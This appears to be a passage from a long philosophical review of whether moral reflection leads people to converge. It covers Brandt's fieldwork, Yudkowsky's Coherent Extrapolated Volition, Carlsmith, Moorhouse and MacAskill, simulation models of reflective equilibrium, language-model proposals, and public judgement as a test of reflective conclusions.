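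These are good reasons to be cautious about Brandt's conclusion, but they don't support the opposite one. Anyone who says the disagreement rested on a hidden difference of belief also has to find the belief and show that correcting it would change someone's mind. Moody-Adams's standard is so demanding that fieldwork could probably never meet it for either conclusion.

The case is also a limited test of convergence because Brandt recorded what people thought and did not follow Hopi adults and white Americans through a long discussion of animal pain. Such a discussion could have changed either group's views. Many of the Americans ate meat, for example, and might have found it hard to explain why a farmer may confine a chicken for profit if a child may not torment a sparrow for fun. Brandt's evidence does count against the simpler claim that people who agree on the facts will already agree about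 right and wrong.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a way to use convergence without anyone having to describe the result in advance. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) asks what an extremely powerful AI should do if its programmers could reliably give it any goal. Yudkowsky did not trust the programmers, or anyone else, to write down the right moral principles. He suggested that the AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be and had "grown up farther together", and act where those wishes agree.

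Yudkowsky's simplest example has two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. In one sense Fred wants box B, and a helpful friend who knew where the diamond was would not just hand him box A. Yudkowsky calls what Fred wants in this sense his volition. In a harder case, Fred wants to kill Steve and tells himself that this would protect other people, when his real motive is hatred. If Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and would be horrified by his plan once the hatred faded, his volition does not include killing Steve.

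Yudkowsky names three things that can go wrong as the AI extrapolates Fred's wishes. Spread occurs when Fred's future wishes depend on chance or on decisions he has not yet made. Muddle occurs when he would complain about getting a banana and also about not getting one. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to Fred as he is now. If the distance is short, he would agree as soon as someone explained the wish, but if it is long, he would find the wish incomprehensible.

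Wishes cohere when many people's extrapolated volitions strongly agree, with little spread or muddle, and few others strongly oppose them. This differs from a majority vote, because a weak and muddled preference of 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong and clear preference of 10 per cent. Yudkowsky also wanted blocking an action to be easier than starting one, so the AI would need much wider agreement to steer people towards a particular future than to keep them away from a particular disaster.

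Where the wishes do not agree, the AI is supposed to leave people's options open rather than guess. If the extrapolation as a whole is too disordered, the AI should put the problem to a programmer, suspend itself or shut down safely. Yudkowsky allowed the programmers to try a small number of other reasonable definitions of what humanity wants, provided that they did not force agreement and someone with an off switch checked the result. He accepted that humanity might turn out to want nothing coherent. Even his rules about coherence were provisional, and before finishing the paper he decided that most of them might belong in a later version of the system, which people's volitions would choose.

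Yudkowsky gave some reasons to expect agreement. Many disputes rest on mistakes of fact or poor solutions to problems, which more knowledge and thought would correct. He also suggested that hatreds tend to cancel out, because each side hates the other, while the wishes of people who love everyone add up. This second argument is less convincing, because two groups that hate each other may both hate a third, and people who wish everyone well still disagree about what is good for people.

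A later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, is more confident. It gives the example of people who all want to avoid being killed by a rogue AI but want different pizza toppings. The friendly AI should prevent the deaths and not interfere with the toppings. If the extrapolated wishes failed to cohere on anything, even survival, the programmers should suspect that they chose a silly way of extrapolating. This is sensible advice for an engineer but much less useful as a test of whether people would converge, because total disagreement would count against the method and never against the prediction.

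The proposal also has to deal with majorities whose reflective wishes are bad. Yudkowsky considered a world in which 80 per cent of people have selfish extrapolated volitions and the other 20 per cent are outvoted and excluded. He called this a real possibility but declined to prevent it with a list of rights, because the programmers would then be deciding for everyone and would get some of the rights wrong. Arbital suggests that minorities could be safer than this implies, because a few people who strongly oppose cruelty to animals should outweigh many who hardly care about it.

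But the rules for weighing strong preferences can be dangerous too. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky accepted an objection by Thomas Cederborg to a bargaining scheme in which, if talks fail, a randomly chosen participant decides everything. Suppose that 1 per cent of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and that this hell would be a hundred times as bad as the best future would be good. If talks failed, the other 99 per cent would face a 99 per cent chance of gaining 1 and a 1 per cent chance of losing 100, an expected value of -0.01. That is slightly worse than nothing, so they would do better to give the 1 per cent the entire future in exchange for a promise of no hell.

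People who would never agree on moral principles might still agree to use coherent extrapolated volition. Arbital compares them to two physicists who dispute the mass of the electron but accept the same experimental method, and admits that it is easier to agree on a method before it has produced an answer. Such people would be willing to live under a shared rule, but they might not presently approve of its result. Yudkowsky expected something about the outcome to horrify people now, as the United States of 2000 would have horrified many Americans in 1800. He did not think anyone would be obliged to change their mind because the extrapolation produced a different view.

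### The many ways to idealise a person

The proposal assumes there is a fact about what each person would want after idealisation. In "On the limits of idealized values" (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that there is a single such fact. He criticises the view that something is valuable for a person if, and because, an idealised version of her would value it. This view would be easy to apply to a robot whose goal is written in one part of its program, because we could give the robot more knowledge without changing the goal. Humans have a mixture of desires, habits and intuitions, and on this view idealisation is supposed to determine what they value. We therefore have no separate record of their values to check whether the idealisation has gone well.

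One might try to describe the right procedure without consulting the person, for instance as one that gives her all the facts. Carlsmith points out that a being who knew all the facts would be nothing like a well-read human. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy that wants to fill the world with complex patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines. The patterns are not conscious, and the giant can explain their appeal only by saying that they are a bit like happiness. Carlsmith could create a world of happy puppies instead. He would agree with the giant if he became him, but this does not settle whether he ought to want to.

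The order of learning may also matter. Suppose that a novel with no false statements or logical errors reliably turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who hears about the novel may regard it as brainwashing, but after reading it she would call it an insight. Whether she is an egoist at heart then depends on whether her ideal self must have read everything, including this book. Full information also doesn't settle how much weight she should give to simple principles against strong intuitions, which is one of the choices that reflective equilibrium leaves to the person.

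Asking a person how she would like to be idealised respects her views, but she may be as divided about methods of reflection as about everything else. Some people would also choose a method that protects their present beliefs from challenge, and it is odd to treat that choice as infallible when the purpose was to correct mistakes. Asking how she would choose if she were already idealised is circular, because her answer could depend on the method used to idealise her. For example, someone brainwashed into caring only about paper clips might well approve of the brainwashing.

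Carlsmith allows that the many procedures might lead to similar results, and that some agreement may survive even if they do not. Hardly any plausible version of him would devote its life to eating bricks or torturing cats, so he can be fairly sure that doing so would be a mistake. Beyond such cases, he thinks a person has to decide which of her possible selves to listen to, and that in doing so she partly creates her values. One reader commented on the essay that someone unsure of her values has little to lose by betting that reflection converges, but someone with firm convictions might give up something she cares about for the more or less arbitrary result of one procedure.

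If Carlsmith is right, convergence between people is harder to define. Each of two people would have many idealised selves, and some of hers might agree with some of his while others did not. Whether the two would agree then has no answer until someone chooses an idealisation procedure. Philosophers still dispute whether they should idealise in this way at all. Reitsma (2026), in *Proceduralist Subjectivism and the Phenomenology of Practical Life*, objects to Marko Jurjako's recent idealised-agent account of reasons, partly because he thinks a simpler form of subjectivism is available.

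### Partial agreement and trade

Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill apply this question to the long-term future in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). They assume that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the value the future could have, which they had argued in an earlier essay. Humanity might still reach such a future through what they call widespread, accurate and motivational convergence, in which most people with power arrive at the correct view of what makes a future good and care enough to act on it.

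This kind of convergence needs people who want to do what is best, whatever it turns out to be, and Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that this motivation is rare. A woman who wants to help the poor and believes that this is best lacks it if she would carry on in the same way after learning that something else was better. They think most people would ignore their more reflective selves if they disliked the advice. Even a sound argument may fail with someone who lacks the background to follow it, as an argument for online privacy would fail with a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC. So the result of ideal reflection could be correct and still have little support among the people who have to live with it.

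Moorhouse and MacAskill reject two arguments for optimism. One is that people already share most of their values, since almost everyone favours health, wealth and autonomy, and many disputes are really about facts. They reply that people with very different ultimate aims all find health and wealth useful. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied desires matter will both want to cure diseases. Once diseases are gone and technology can reshape lives almost at will, the first may want to create undifferentiated bliss, with hardly any desires left to satisfy, and the second may find that future nearly worthless.

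Some present agreement is also a response to pressure. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, when its president announced a revelation after years of pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. People have also reflected very little so far, so their views may still diverge, just as two walkers who set out from the same spot will be close together after ten metres whichever way they go, but may be far apart after a hundred miles. This comparison assumes that reflection is at least partly a random walk. Someone like Parfit would deny that, but present agreement cannot show that he is right.

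The other argument appeals to moral progress. Views on slavery, democracy and the position of women have improved in much of the world, and whatever improved them might go on working. This is close to Smith's evidence, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think it is weak. We judge past values by modern ones, so history will seem to have moved towards them. The change might have been a single large shift that could have gone differently, or industrial economies may happen to reward liberal values, in which case the trend could end when machines do most of the work. Past progress also owed much to oppressed groups who organised and protested, which chickens and people who do not exist yet cannot do.

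Their main argument against convergence has two cases, depending on whether there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks. If there are, the correct view may well seem alien to most people, who might then avoid learning it, or learn it and not act on it, as many do with their obligations to give to charity. If there are no such truths, people might still converge by idealising their own values, but nothing would ensure that they did. Even two people who had both become classical utilitarians would have to agree on which of countless possible experiences contain the most pleasure, and on what sort of brain produces them most efficiently.

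Moorhouse and MacAskill set a demanding standard of near-complete agreement because they believe that a small moral error could lose most of the value of the future. Citizens can settle the rules of a hospital or a tax system with far less agreement, so the argument does not count much against more modest claims that reflection brings people closer together.

Moorhouse and MacAskill put more hope in partial agreement. If only a minority, perhaps a very small one, reaches the correct view and wants to act on it, its members could still get much of what they want by trading with everyone else. Bob might agree to recycle if Annie, who cares about recycling, stops dropping litter, which bothers him. On a far larger scale, people with ordinary tastes might take the Milky Way and leave the more distant galaxies to total utilitarians, who want as much well-being as possible and don't mind where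 it is. Both groups would get nearly everything they hoped for without having to persuade each other.

Trade works best between people who want different things, and may do little for people who want the same things for different purposes. Two believers who agree that worship matters most but worship different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. Groups that believe they should use every available resource for one highly specific end likewise have less to offer each other.

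Threats are a more serious problem. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat a great many of them unless people who do care give up their resources. Even if people carried out only a few such threats, the harm could cancel much of the gain from trade, particularly if bad things count for more than good ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they have not studied this closely. After working through the arguments, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at 5 to 10 per cent of what it might be, up from less than 1 per cent in his earlier book.

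The gains from trade also depend on who has power and how collective decisions are made. If only a few people hold power, there may be no one among them who accepts the correct view and would bargain for it. Majority rule spreads power more widely, but a majority can ban something it cares little about and a minority values highly, even when the minority would have paid to keep it.

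## Computer models of reflective equilibrium

Researchers cannot test predictions about ideal reflection by watching people do it, but they can run a much simplified version on a computer thousands of times from different starting points and count how often the results agree. To write such a program, they have to replace loose phrases such as "fit together" with exact rules. For example, they have to decide how much weight to give a neat principle that contradicts a judgement.

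Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, supplied one set of rules for modelling reflective equilibrium. Two later simulation studies of whether reasoners converge seem to have opposite results. Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, concludes that reflective equilibrium increases agreement. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, conclude that a community will find it surprisingly hard to settle on even a small number of equilibria.

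### How the model scores a set of beliefs

In the model of Beisbart and colleagues, a topic is a fixed pool of sentences that includes the negation of every sentence in it. Arguments link the sentences, so that some imply others. A simulated reasoner, or agent, has commitments (C), the sentences it accepts, and a theory (T), the sentences that serve as its principles. It may have no view on some sentences. It never accepts both a sentence and its negation, but its commitments may still conflict because of the arguments that link them. Its theory must be fully consistent.

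Three measures, each with a maximum of 1, say how good a combination of commitments and theory is:

- **Account** measures how well the theory fits the commitments. There is a penalty of 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and of 0.3 for each sentence that the theory implies but the agent has not accepted. To get the score, divide the total penalty by the size of the pool (counting a sentence and its negation as one), square the result and subtract it from 1.
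- **Systematicity** favours theories that imply a lot from few principles. Take the number of principles minus one, divide it by the number of sentences that follow from the theory, including the principles themselves, then square and subtract from 1 as before. Any theory with a single principle scores 1.
- **Faithfulness** measures how much of the starting point survives. There is a penalty of 1 for each initial commitment that the agent has dropped or reversed, and none for new commitments. The rest of the calculation is the same as for account.

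The overall score is a weighted sum, Z = a₁·account + a₂·systematicity + a₃·faithfulness, where the three weights add up to 1.

The agent first keeps its commitments fixed and picks the theory that gives the highest Z. It then keeps that theory fixed and picks the commitments that give the highest Z. If several options tie and its current one is not among them, the program chooses one of them at random. The agent repeats these two steps until neither changes anything.

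Beisbart and colleagues prove that the process always stops and that Z never falls during it. The process may stop before reaching the best combination, because each step changes only half of the agent's position. However, it reached a best-scoring combination in 95 per cent of 500 runs from random starting points. The agent is in full equilibrium if no other combination scores higher and its commitments are exactly the sentences that follow from its theory.

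### The trolley in four sentences

Freivogel illustrates the model with four sentences, which come from Tanja Rechnitzer's reconstruction of a 2008 article by Judith Jarvis Thomson:

1. A judge must not have an innocent person executed to save five hostages from rioters.
2. A bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five.
3. A bystander on a bridge must not push a man into the trolley's path to save five workmen.
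4. A person must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone else.

The agent initially accepts sentences 1, 2 and 3 and has no view on sentence 4, the general ban on killing to save others. Sentence 4 implies sentences 1 and 3 but contradicts sentence 2. Freivogel sets the weights at 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness.

The agent first looks for a theory. Faithfulness does not depend on the theory, so it can be left out of this comparison. The formulas give these scores for some of the candidates:

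| Candidate theory | Account | Systematicity | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The general ban (4) | 0.894 | 1 | 0.842 |
| All three judgements (1, 2, 3) | 0.994 | 0.75 | 0.809 |
| The judge and the diverted trolley (1, 2) | 0.894 | 0.889 | 0.803 |
| The diverted trolley alone (2) | 0.669 | 1 | 0.718 |

The general ban beats a theory that simply lists the three judgements because it is simpler. The ban contradicts one commitment, for a penalty of 1, and implies one sentence the agent has not yet accepted (the ban itself), for a penalty of 0.3, so its account score is 1 − (1.3/4)², or 0.894. The list fits the judgements almost perfectly, but it uses three principles to imply four sentences (the fourth is the negation of the ban), so its systematicity is only 1 − (2/4)², or 0.75.

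Next the agent keeps the ban and reconsiders its commitments. Its total score is 0.994 if it accepts the ban and reverses its view of the bystander, 0.991 if it suspends judgement about the bystander, and 0.966 if it accepts the ban but still thinks that the bystander may divert the trolley. So it concludes that the bystander must not divert the trolley, and no further step improves the score. Thomson reached the same conclusion in her article by a different argument.

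The faithfulness measure penalises the agent equally for reversing a judgement and for dropping it, whereas a person might well hesitate longer before reversing one. The agent also can't be more confident of one judgement than of another. Beisbart and colleagues say they could add degrees of confidence but left them out to keep the model simple. Someone who was much surer about the bystander than about the judge might keep the judgement that this agent gives up.

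The outcome also depends on the weights. If account has a weight of 0.65 and systematicity 0.25, the list of three judgements scores 0.834 at the first step and the general ban scores 0.831. The agent then rejects the ban, keeps its view of the bystander and stops there, although the position built on the ban would still have a higher total score (0.994 against 0.938). Two agents with the same judgements and the same arguments can therefore disagree about the bystander because one gives systematicity slightly more weight.

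Beisbart and colleagues do not claim to know the right weights. They mention that reflective equilibrium might require particular weights, that the weights might depend on the topic, or that each person might be free to choose them. They think Brandt's charge of conservatism has no general answer until someone sets the weights, because an agent that gives faithfulness more weight will stay closer to its starting views.

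### Pairs of random starting points

Freivogel ran the model on 13,000 randomly generated sets of arguments, each built from seven sentences with no particular content. He ran each set from two random starting points, for a total of 26,000 runs. He searched for weights that often led to full equilibrium. He counted only full equilibria as results, because critics could hardly blame the method for the conclusions of agents who could still improve.

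Of the 26,000 runs, 13,621 reached at least one full equilibrium, and 10,440 of these reached only one. In the other 23 per cent of successful runs, the agent could reach different equilibria from the same starting point, depending on how the program broke ties. In a small example from Beisbart and colleagues, an agent accepts five sentences, and two rival principles each imply three of them. The agent can't adopt both principles, and since they do equally well, the program picks one at random. Kelly and McGrath conceded intrapersonal convergence, which in this model is usual but not guaranteed.

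Convergence between agents was less common. In 2,444 of the pairs, both agents had exactly one full equilibrium, and in 648 of these it was the same one. Freivogel considers this rate of 27 per cent respectable, given that the starting points were random. But counting only these pairs favours convergence, and the 648 matches are only 5 per cent of the original 13,000 pairs.

He then used a weaker standard, under which two positions are compatible if someone could accept both without contradiction. The share of compatible pairs rose from 7 per cent before reflection to 31 per cent after it. Of the pairs that began incompatible, 27 per cent became compatible, while 17 per cent of those that began compatible became incompatible. Freivogel also compared the positions sentence by sentence and found that the typical pair ended slightly closer. The gain was a little larger for pairs that started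 far apart.

The rise in compatibility overstates how far the agents moved towards each other. Two positions count as incompatible whenever either is inconsistent on its own, and Freivogel notes that this was common among the random starting points. Part of the rise therefore comes from agents removing contradictions from their own views. Compatible agents may also have little in common, because one can have a view on a question where the other has none.

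Freivogel used a second set of runs to test the complaint that with reflective equilibrium "anything goes". For each of 30 sets of arguments, he started an agent from each of the 2,186 possible positions on the seven sentences. A median of 870 starting positions per set led to a full equilibrium, but the median number of different equilibria reached was only 22. So agents with very different initial views often reach the same equilibrium.

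This is a large reduction, but the scoring makes some reduction likely. Theories with few principles score better, and seven sentences and their negations allow at most 14 theories with a single principle. If 22 endpoints were equally easy to reach, two agents would match by luck about 5 per cent of the time. Some endpoints are reached from far more starting points than others, so the true figure is higher, but the 27 per cent in the first set of runs is probably more than luck.

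The same runs also produced a result that favours the critics. In all 30 sets of arguments, every sentence was accepted at some endpoint and its negation at another. Reflection eliminated most combinations of views but did not settle any question for everyone. Freivogel does not think this confirms the complaint, because an agent with one particular starting point could almost never justify everything in this way (it happened in 8 of 30,879 runs). His own conclusion is pluralist, and he recommends that people report an equilibrium together with the starting point and weights that led to it.

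### Rules that grow case by case

Baumgaertner and Lassiter wanted to model the way philosophers consider cases one at a time and keep thinking up new ones. They represent a case as a string of yes-or-no answers about its features. A rule has a central case and a tolerance, the proportion of features in which another case may differ from the central case and still fall under the rule. If cases have four features and the tolerance is a quarter, a rule centred on YYYY covers that case and the four others that differ from it in one feature. The simulations use five features, which gives 32 cases and, excluding trivial rules, 128 possible equilibria.

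Some cases come with an intuition that the agent should accept them or reject them. An agent takes the cases in turn and sorts each one by its rule. If an intuition disagrees with the rule, the agent has four options:

- move the centre of the rule to suit the intuition
- raise or lower the tolerance to suit the intuition
- suppress the intuition and follow the rule
- postpone the case, and later decide it without the intuition

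Some agents nearly always use the same option, and others choose at random. An agent never reopens a case it has decided, and it may change its rule only in ways that preserve its earlier decisions. These restrictions guarantee that every agent finishes with a rule that fits all its decisions.

One of the paper's examples shows how quickly two agents can diverge. Suppose, for illustration, that the cases are broken promises, with four features: whether breaking the promise prevents serious harm, whether the promise was trivial, whether the other person would forgive it, and whether she had any warning. Both agents follow a rule that excuses YYYN (yes to the first three, no to the last) and any case that differs from it in one feature. They then consider NYYY, in which someone breaks a trivial promise to a forgiving friend, with fair warning but without preventing any harm. Both feel that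 this is excusable, but their rule condemns it because it differs from their central case, YYYN, in two features.

One agent moves its centre to NYYN and the other to YYYY. Both have made the smallest change that lets in the new case, and both still excuse the old central case. But their new rules give different results for six of the sixteen possible cases. Reflective equilibrium, as philosophers usually describe it, has no criterion for deciding which agent made the better change.

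Each simulation had ten agents, who could finish with anything from one shared equilibrium to ten different ones. Agents with little in common finished with nearly ten. Starting with different rules especially hindered agreement. Even the best average result for agents who did so was further from a single shared equilibrium than the worst average result for agents who started with the same rule.

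Agents who started with the same rule still diverged. They diverged more when more cases came with intuitions, because each clash between intuition and rule was another chance to respond differently. Agreeing on which features mattered most helped only a little. Agents who preferred to change their tolerance stayed closer together than agents who moved the centre, since they had fewer rules to choose from, but some of them lowered their tolerance until they accepted no cases.

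The agents did not often reach a shared equilibrium unless they had nearly everything in common: the first rule, the way of handling conflicts, the ranking of features, the proportion of cases with intuitions and the order of the cases. Baumgaertner and Lassiter think real people are very unlikely ever to be so alike. They also tried giving the intuitions a pattern, so that agents were inclined to accept a case only if it had a certain key feature. This made agreement more likely when few cases came with intuitions, but made no visible difference when more than about a tenth did.

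In the runs with a shared first rule, the agents begin in complete agreement, so they can only keep that agreement or lose it. If no case came with an intuition, they would all apply the same rule and still agree at the end, without having reflected on anything. The results therefore show more about how easily reflection can break up an agreement than about whether it could bring people who initially disagree to agree.

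Baumgaertner and Lassiter argue that their simplifications make success easier, so real people should do no better than their agents. This seems right about one agent's chance of reaching an equilibrium, but the ban on reopening cases may make it harder for two agents to reach the same one. An agent that meets an unusual case early cannot revise its decision later, whereas a person could reconsider. They acknowledge in their conclusion that guaranteeing each agent an equilibrium hinders agreement between agents.

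### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Much of the apparent conflict comes from how the two studies measure agreement. Baumgaertner and Lassiter count the different equilibria among ten agents, while Freivogel compares agents two at a time. If each agent is equally likely to reach any of four equilibria, two agents will match a quarter of the time, which is close to Freivogel's figure, but all ten will match only about once in 262,000 trials. Agents in both studies usually fail to reach exactly the same equilibrium.

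Freivogel's more encouraging results use weaker standards, such as whether agents' views are compatible. His agents may leave questions open, so two of them can hold different views without contradicting each other. Compatibility has no useful counterpart in Baumgaertner and Lassiter's model. Their agents have to accept or reject every case, so any two with different verdicts contradict each other. Freivogel's agents are more like real people in that they can leave moral questions open, as people very often do.

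The agents also search in different ways. Freivogel's agents compare every consistent theory at each step, so the order of cases cannot affect them, and only ties can lead them to different results. Hardly anyone reflects this way. Baumgaertner and Lassiter's agents consider one case at a time and commit themselves as they go, which makes path dependence much more likely. A person who can revisit old decisions but cannot survey every theory is somewhere in between.

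The remaining difference is systematicity, which Freivogel thinks explains why his agents converge. A preference for theories with few principles and many consequences rules out most of the theories an agent might adopt, so agents are more likely to choose the same or compatible ones. In further simulations, he found that the share of compatible results was low when systematicity had little weight and high when it had a lot. Baumgaertner and Lassiter's model includes no such preference, because every rule has one centre and one tolerance, so no rule is simpler than another.

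Freivogel thinks that critics of reflective equilibrium have underestimated systematicity, and his simulations support him. But the simulations don't show that agents who converge because of systematicity have found a better view. The trolley agent gave up its judgement about the bystander for a simpler theory, and someone who thinks morality is complicated would not accept simplicity as a reason to do that. Freivogel also made all his agents value simplicity equally from the start, so their agreement partly reflects that choice.

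Baumgaertner and Lassiter advise against ranking the two models because the models represent different kinds of reflection. Together, the studies suggest that convergence depends on details that philosophers rarely specify, such as whether a person may reconsider cases she has already judged and how much she values a simple theory.

### What the models leave out

Agents in each of Freivogel's pairs also agree about which arguments are valid. Background theories enter the model only through these arguments, so the agents share those theories too. In real disputes, people often disagree about both. Two people arguing about abortion may disagree about whether a ban on killing applies to an embryo, and in the model they would then have different sets of arguments. The simulations therefore test only whether agents with different commitments converge if they already agree on what follows from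 what.

Seven sentences is also a very small pool. Rechnitzer's application of reflective equilibrium to a precautionary principle has more than a hundred elements, and a pool of a hundred sentences allows about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup> positions, far too many for a computer to compare. Freivogel expects larger pools to produce more ties, and so more equilibria. In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) tested variants in which an agent considers only positions close to its present one. This makes larger pools computable, but the agents reached the best position less reliably as the pool grew.

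The most important omission is that the agents never talk to each other. Each reflects alone, and the researchers compare the agents' conclusions afterwards. Freivogel agrees with Scanlon that people who reach drastically different results should re-examine their own, but he leaves open whether this would make their views converge or diverge.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that agents who shared their rules and verdicts would agree sooner and more often, especially if some had more influence than others. They compare this with the way courts follow precedent, and with a teacher who presents a thought experiment and tells students which answer most philosophers accept. These practices produce agreement, but the students may just be deferring to the teacher. A model with interacting agents would have to distinguish agents persuaded by an argument from agents who follow whoever has the most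 influence, which is also difficult in groups of real people.

Neither model includes a public outside the group. Freivogel compares the agents' starting points with each other and their conclusions with each other. To represent a public that has not reflected, he would also have to compare one agent's conclusion with another agent's starting point. He could do this with his existing measures, and it would show whether reflection moves people's views away from the views of those who have not reflected. Willingness to live under a rule one disagrees with would be harder to add, because the agents can only accept a rule, reject it or have no view on it.

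### Proposals to use language models

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can work with ordinary sentences and long arguments, so researchers might use them to simulate reflection on a realistic scale. In the draft paper *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) suggests that they could support a computational version of wide reflective equilibrium by comparing principles, pointing out inconsistent judgements and inventing counterexamples. He also warns that, because developers train language models to sound moderate, a model may produce a polished compromise where people still disagree.

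Neuman compares the judgements of people and language models on classic moral dilemmas. He varies the identities of the people involved and imposes limits on identity modelled on Rawls's original position. The comparison can show whether a language model gives the same verdicts as people, but not whether anyone's verdicts would converge after they adjusted their principles and judgements to fit together.

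Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, argues that developers already do something similar to reflective equilibrium when they train a language model to behave well, since they repeatedly test its answers, criticise them and train it again. He sees an important difference in Constitutional AI, Anthropic's technique in which a language model criticises and revises its answers to fit a written list of principles, because the principles are not revised in response. Brophy recommends adjusting each to fit the other. His argument is conceptual and leaves open whether two developers who followed his advice would end up with the same principles.

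Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, come closer to running the process. They argue that several techniques that can make language models more accurate without giving them the correct answers work by making a model's answers to different questions more coherent. They define coherence as how probable the answers are when taken together, and regard reflective equilibrium as a philosophical description of where such a process might end.

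In their example, someone guesses which sauces a person has on her burger and fries. There is a 30 per cent chance that she has mayonnaise on both, and a 17.5 per cent chance that she has mustard on the burger and ketchup on the fries. Mayonnaise on both is the more coherent guess, even though mustard is likelier than mayonnaise for the burger considered by itself. With many questions, there are too many combinations to compare, so Qiu and colleagues use a program that picks one question at random, has the language model answer it again in light of all its other answers, and repeats this many times.

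In preliminary experiments, they found that measures of coherence were a better guide to truthfulness than asking a language model to judge the answers. They aim for accuracy, which one can check on questions with known answers, and not for moral agreement. Their theory also makes assumptions that are in dispute in the moral case. One is that the order in which a language model takes in its answers does not affect how coherent they are, which rules out one kind of path dependence. They say it is unclear how closely this holds in practice.

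In their proof, accuracy also depends on the probabilities the language model starts with. If its original training has given it a good approximation of the process that produces correct answers, making its answers more coherent should make them more accurate. In ethics, this again raises Brandt's objection about the credibility of the initial beliefs.

Qiu and colleagues do allow for a kind of interaction. They show that a debate between two copies of a language model, each rewriting its argument in reply to the other, is an instance of the same process. But the process determines only how probable each pair of arguments is, and neither copy has to concede. Even if the copies did agree, their agreement would be no better evidence than agreement in a seminar of like-minded people, because both copies had the same training. It would be more informative to start with language models that had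 different training and opposed moral commitments, and then ask people outside the experiment what they thought of the result.

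## Whether public judgement can test a reflective conclusion

Suppose a group of careful reasoners concludes that hospitals should allocate scarce organs by lottery, and most people outside the group think this is wrong. The reasoners have spent months on the question, and most of the public only a few minutes. The disagreement could still count against the conclusion in two ways. It may be evidence that the public noticed something the reasoners missed. Even if the reasoners have made no mistake, it matters whether members of the public can accept the rule, because they will be the ones waiting for organs.

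### Evidence and legitimacy

Philosophers share a training and may have little direct experience of poverty or serious illness. Baderin (2017), in *Reflective equilibrium: individual or public?*, argues that comparing their views with the public's can expose the resulting biases. She draws on Catherine Elgin's point that a widely shared conviction has probably survived more challenges than one held by a single person, because the people who share it have led different lives. But their agreement adds little support if they all learned it from the same source.

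In his later work, Rawls gave a different reason to care about what other people accept. He thought that free people who reason well will go on disagreeing about religion and how to live, which he called the fact of reasonable pluralism. He therefore stopped expecting citizens to agree on a whole moral theory and looked for an overlapping consensus, in which people with different outlooks accept the same political principles for their own reasons. A believer may support freedom of worship because she thinks forced faith is worthless, and an atheist may support it because he doesn't want officials telling him what to believe.

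Rawls also wanted principles to be stable, meaning that people who live under them keep supporting them voluntarily. Gustavsson and Lindblom (2023), in *Justification of principles for healthcare priority setting*, apply this idea to public health services. If citizens cannot accept how a service sets priorities, they may become less willing to pay for it through taxes, and doctors and nurses may become less willing to work in it, even if the priorities are morally correct.

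Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, uses Rawls's idea to ask which principles should govern AI. He argues that even if someone discovered the true moral theory, she would have no reliable way to convince everyone by evidence and reasoning. If she built it into a powerful AI system, she would impose her values on people who reject them. Gabriel therefore wants a fair way to choose principles. He considers finding an overlapping consensus (perhaps on human rights), asking what people would choose if they did not know their own position in society, and using democratic procedures. He adds that actually endorsing a principle binds people in a way that a good argument for it does not.

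People can endorse the same principle but mean different things by it. Gabriel cites a review of 84 documents on AI ethics, which found that they were converging on five principles, including transparency and fairness. But the documents differed on what the principles meant and to whom they applied. A poll in which nearly everyone approves of "fairness" would likewise be almost no evidence that the public accepts a particular conclusion about fairness.

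Public opinion can affect whether a rule is legitimate without being evidence of whether the rule is right, and vice versa. If most people reject a vaccination rule because of a false rumour, their opposition is no evidence that the rule is wrong, but officials still have to decide whether they may enforce it. Conversely, a foreigner who will never live under the rule may point out a case that its authors overlooked. Present opinion is a rough substitute for two kinds of public acceptance: opinion after reflection, which is the most useful as evidence, and willingness to live under the rule, which is the most useful for judging legitimacy.

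### Who supplies the principles and the judgements

Baderin is interested only in evidence. She assumes that reflective equilibrium aims at moral truth and deals with legitimacy elsewhere. She divides the work of reflection into three jobs: supplying principles, supplying judgements about cases, and reconciling them. Philosophers have distributed these jobs differently:

| Position | Principles come from | Judgements about cases come from | Who reconciles them |
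|---|---|---|---|
| Daniels, DePaul, Scanlon | the philosopher | the philosopher | the philosopher |
| Wolff and de-Shalit | the philosopher and the public | the philosopher and the public | the philosopher, perhaps with the public |
| Miller | the public | the philosopher | the philosopher |
| The early Rawls | the philosopher | the public | the philosopher |

For Daniels, the beliefs that have to fit together are one person's. Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit wanted to include other people's views. For their book *Disadvantage* (2007), they interviewed disadvantaged people and professionals who worked with them, hoping to learn from the interviewees' theories as well as their intuitions. They called this public reflective equilibrium.

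Baderin thinks Wolff and de-Shalit expected too much. Few people hold anything as definite as a moral principle, and their general opinions often conflict with their verdicts on cases. Christopher Freiman and Shaun Nichols found that people reject the general claim that someone can deserve extra rewards for a lucky talent, but tend to say in concrete cases that the more talented person deserves more. Wolff and de-Shalit offer no rule for deciding whether the general opinion or the verdict on cases is the public's view. They added one item to their list of what people need, the ability to communicate in the local language, but mostly reinterpreted other answers to fit their existing categories. Researchers who can reinterpret answers this freely will seldom find that the public disagrees with them.

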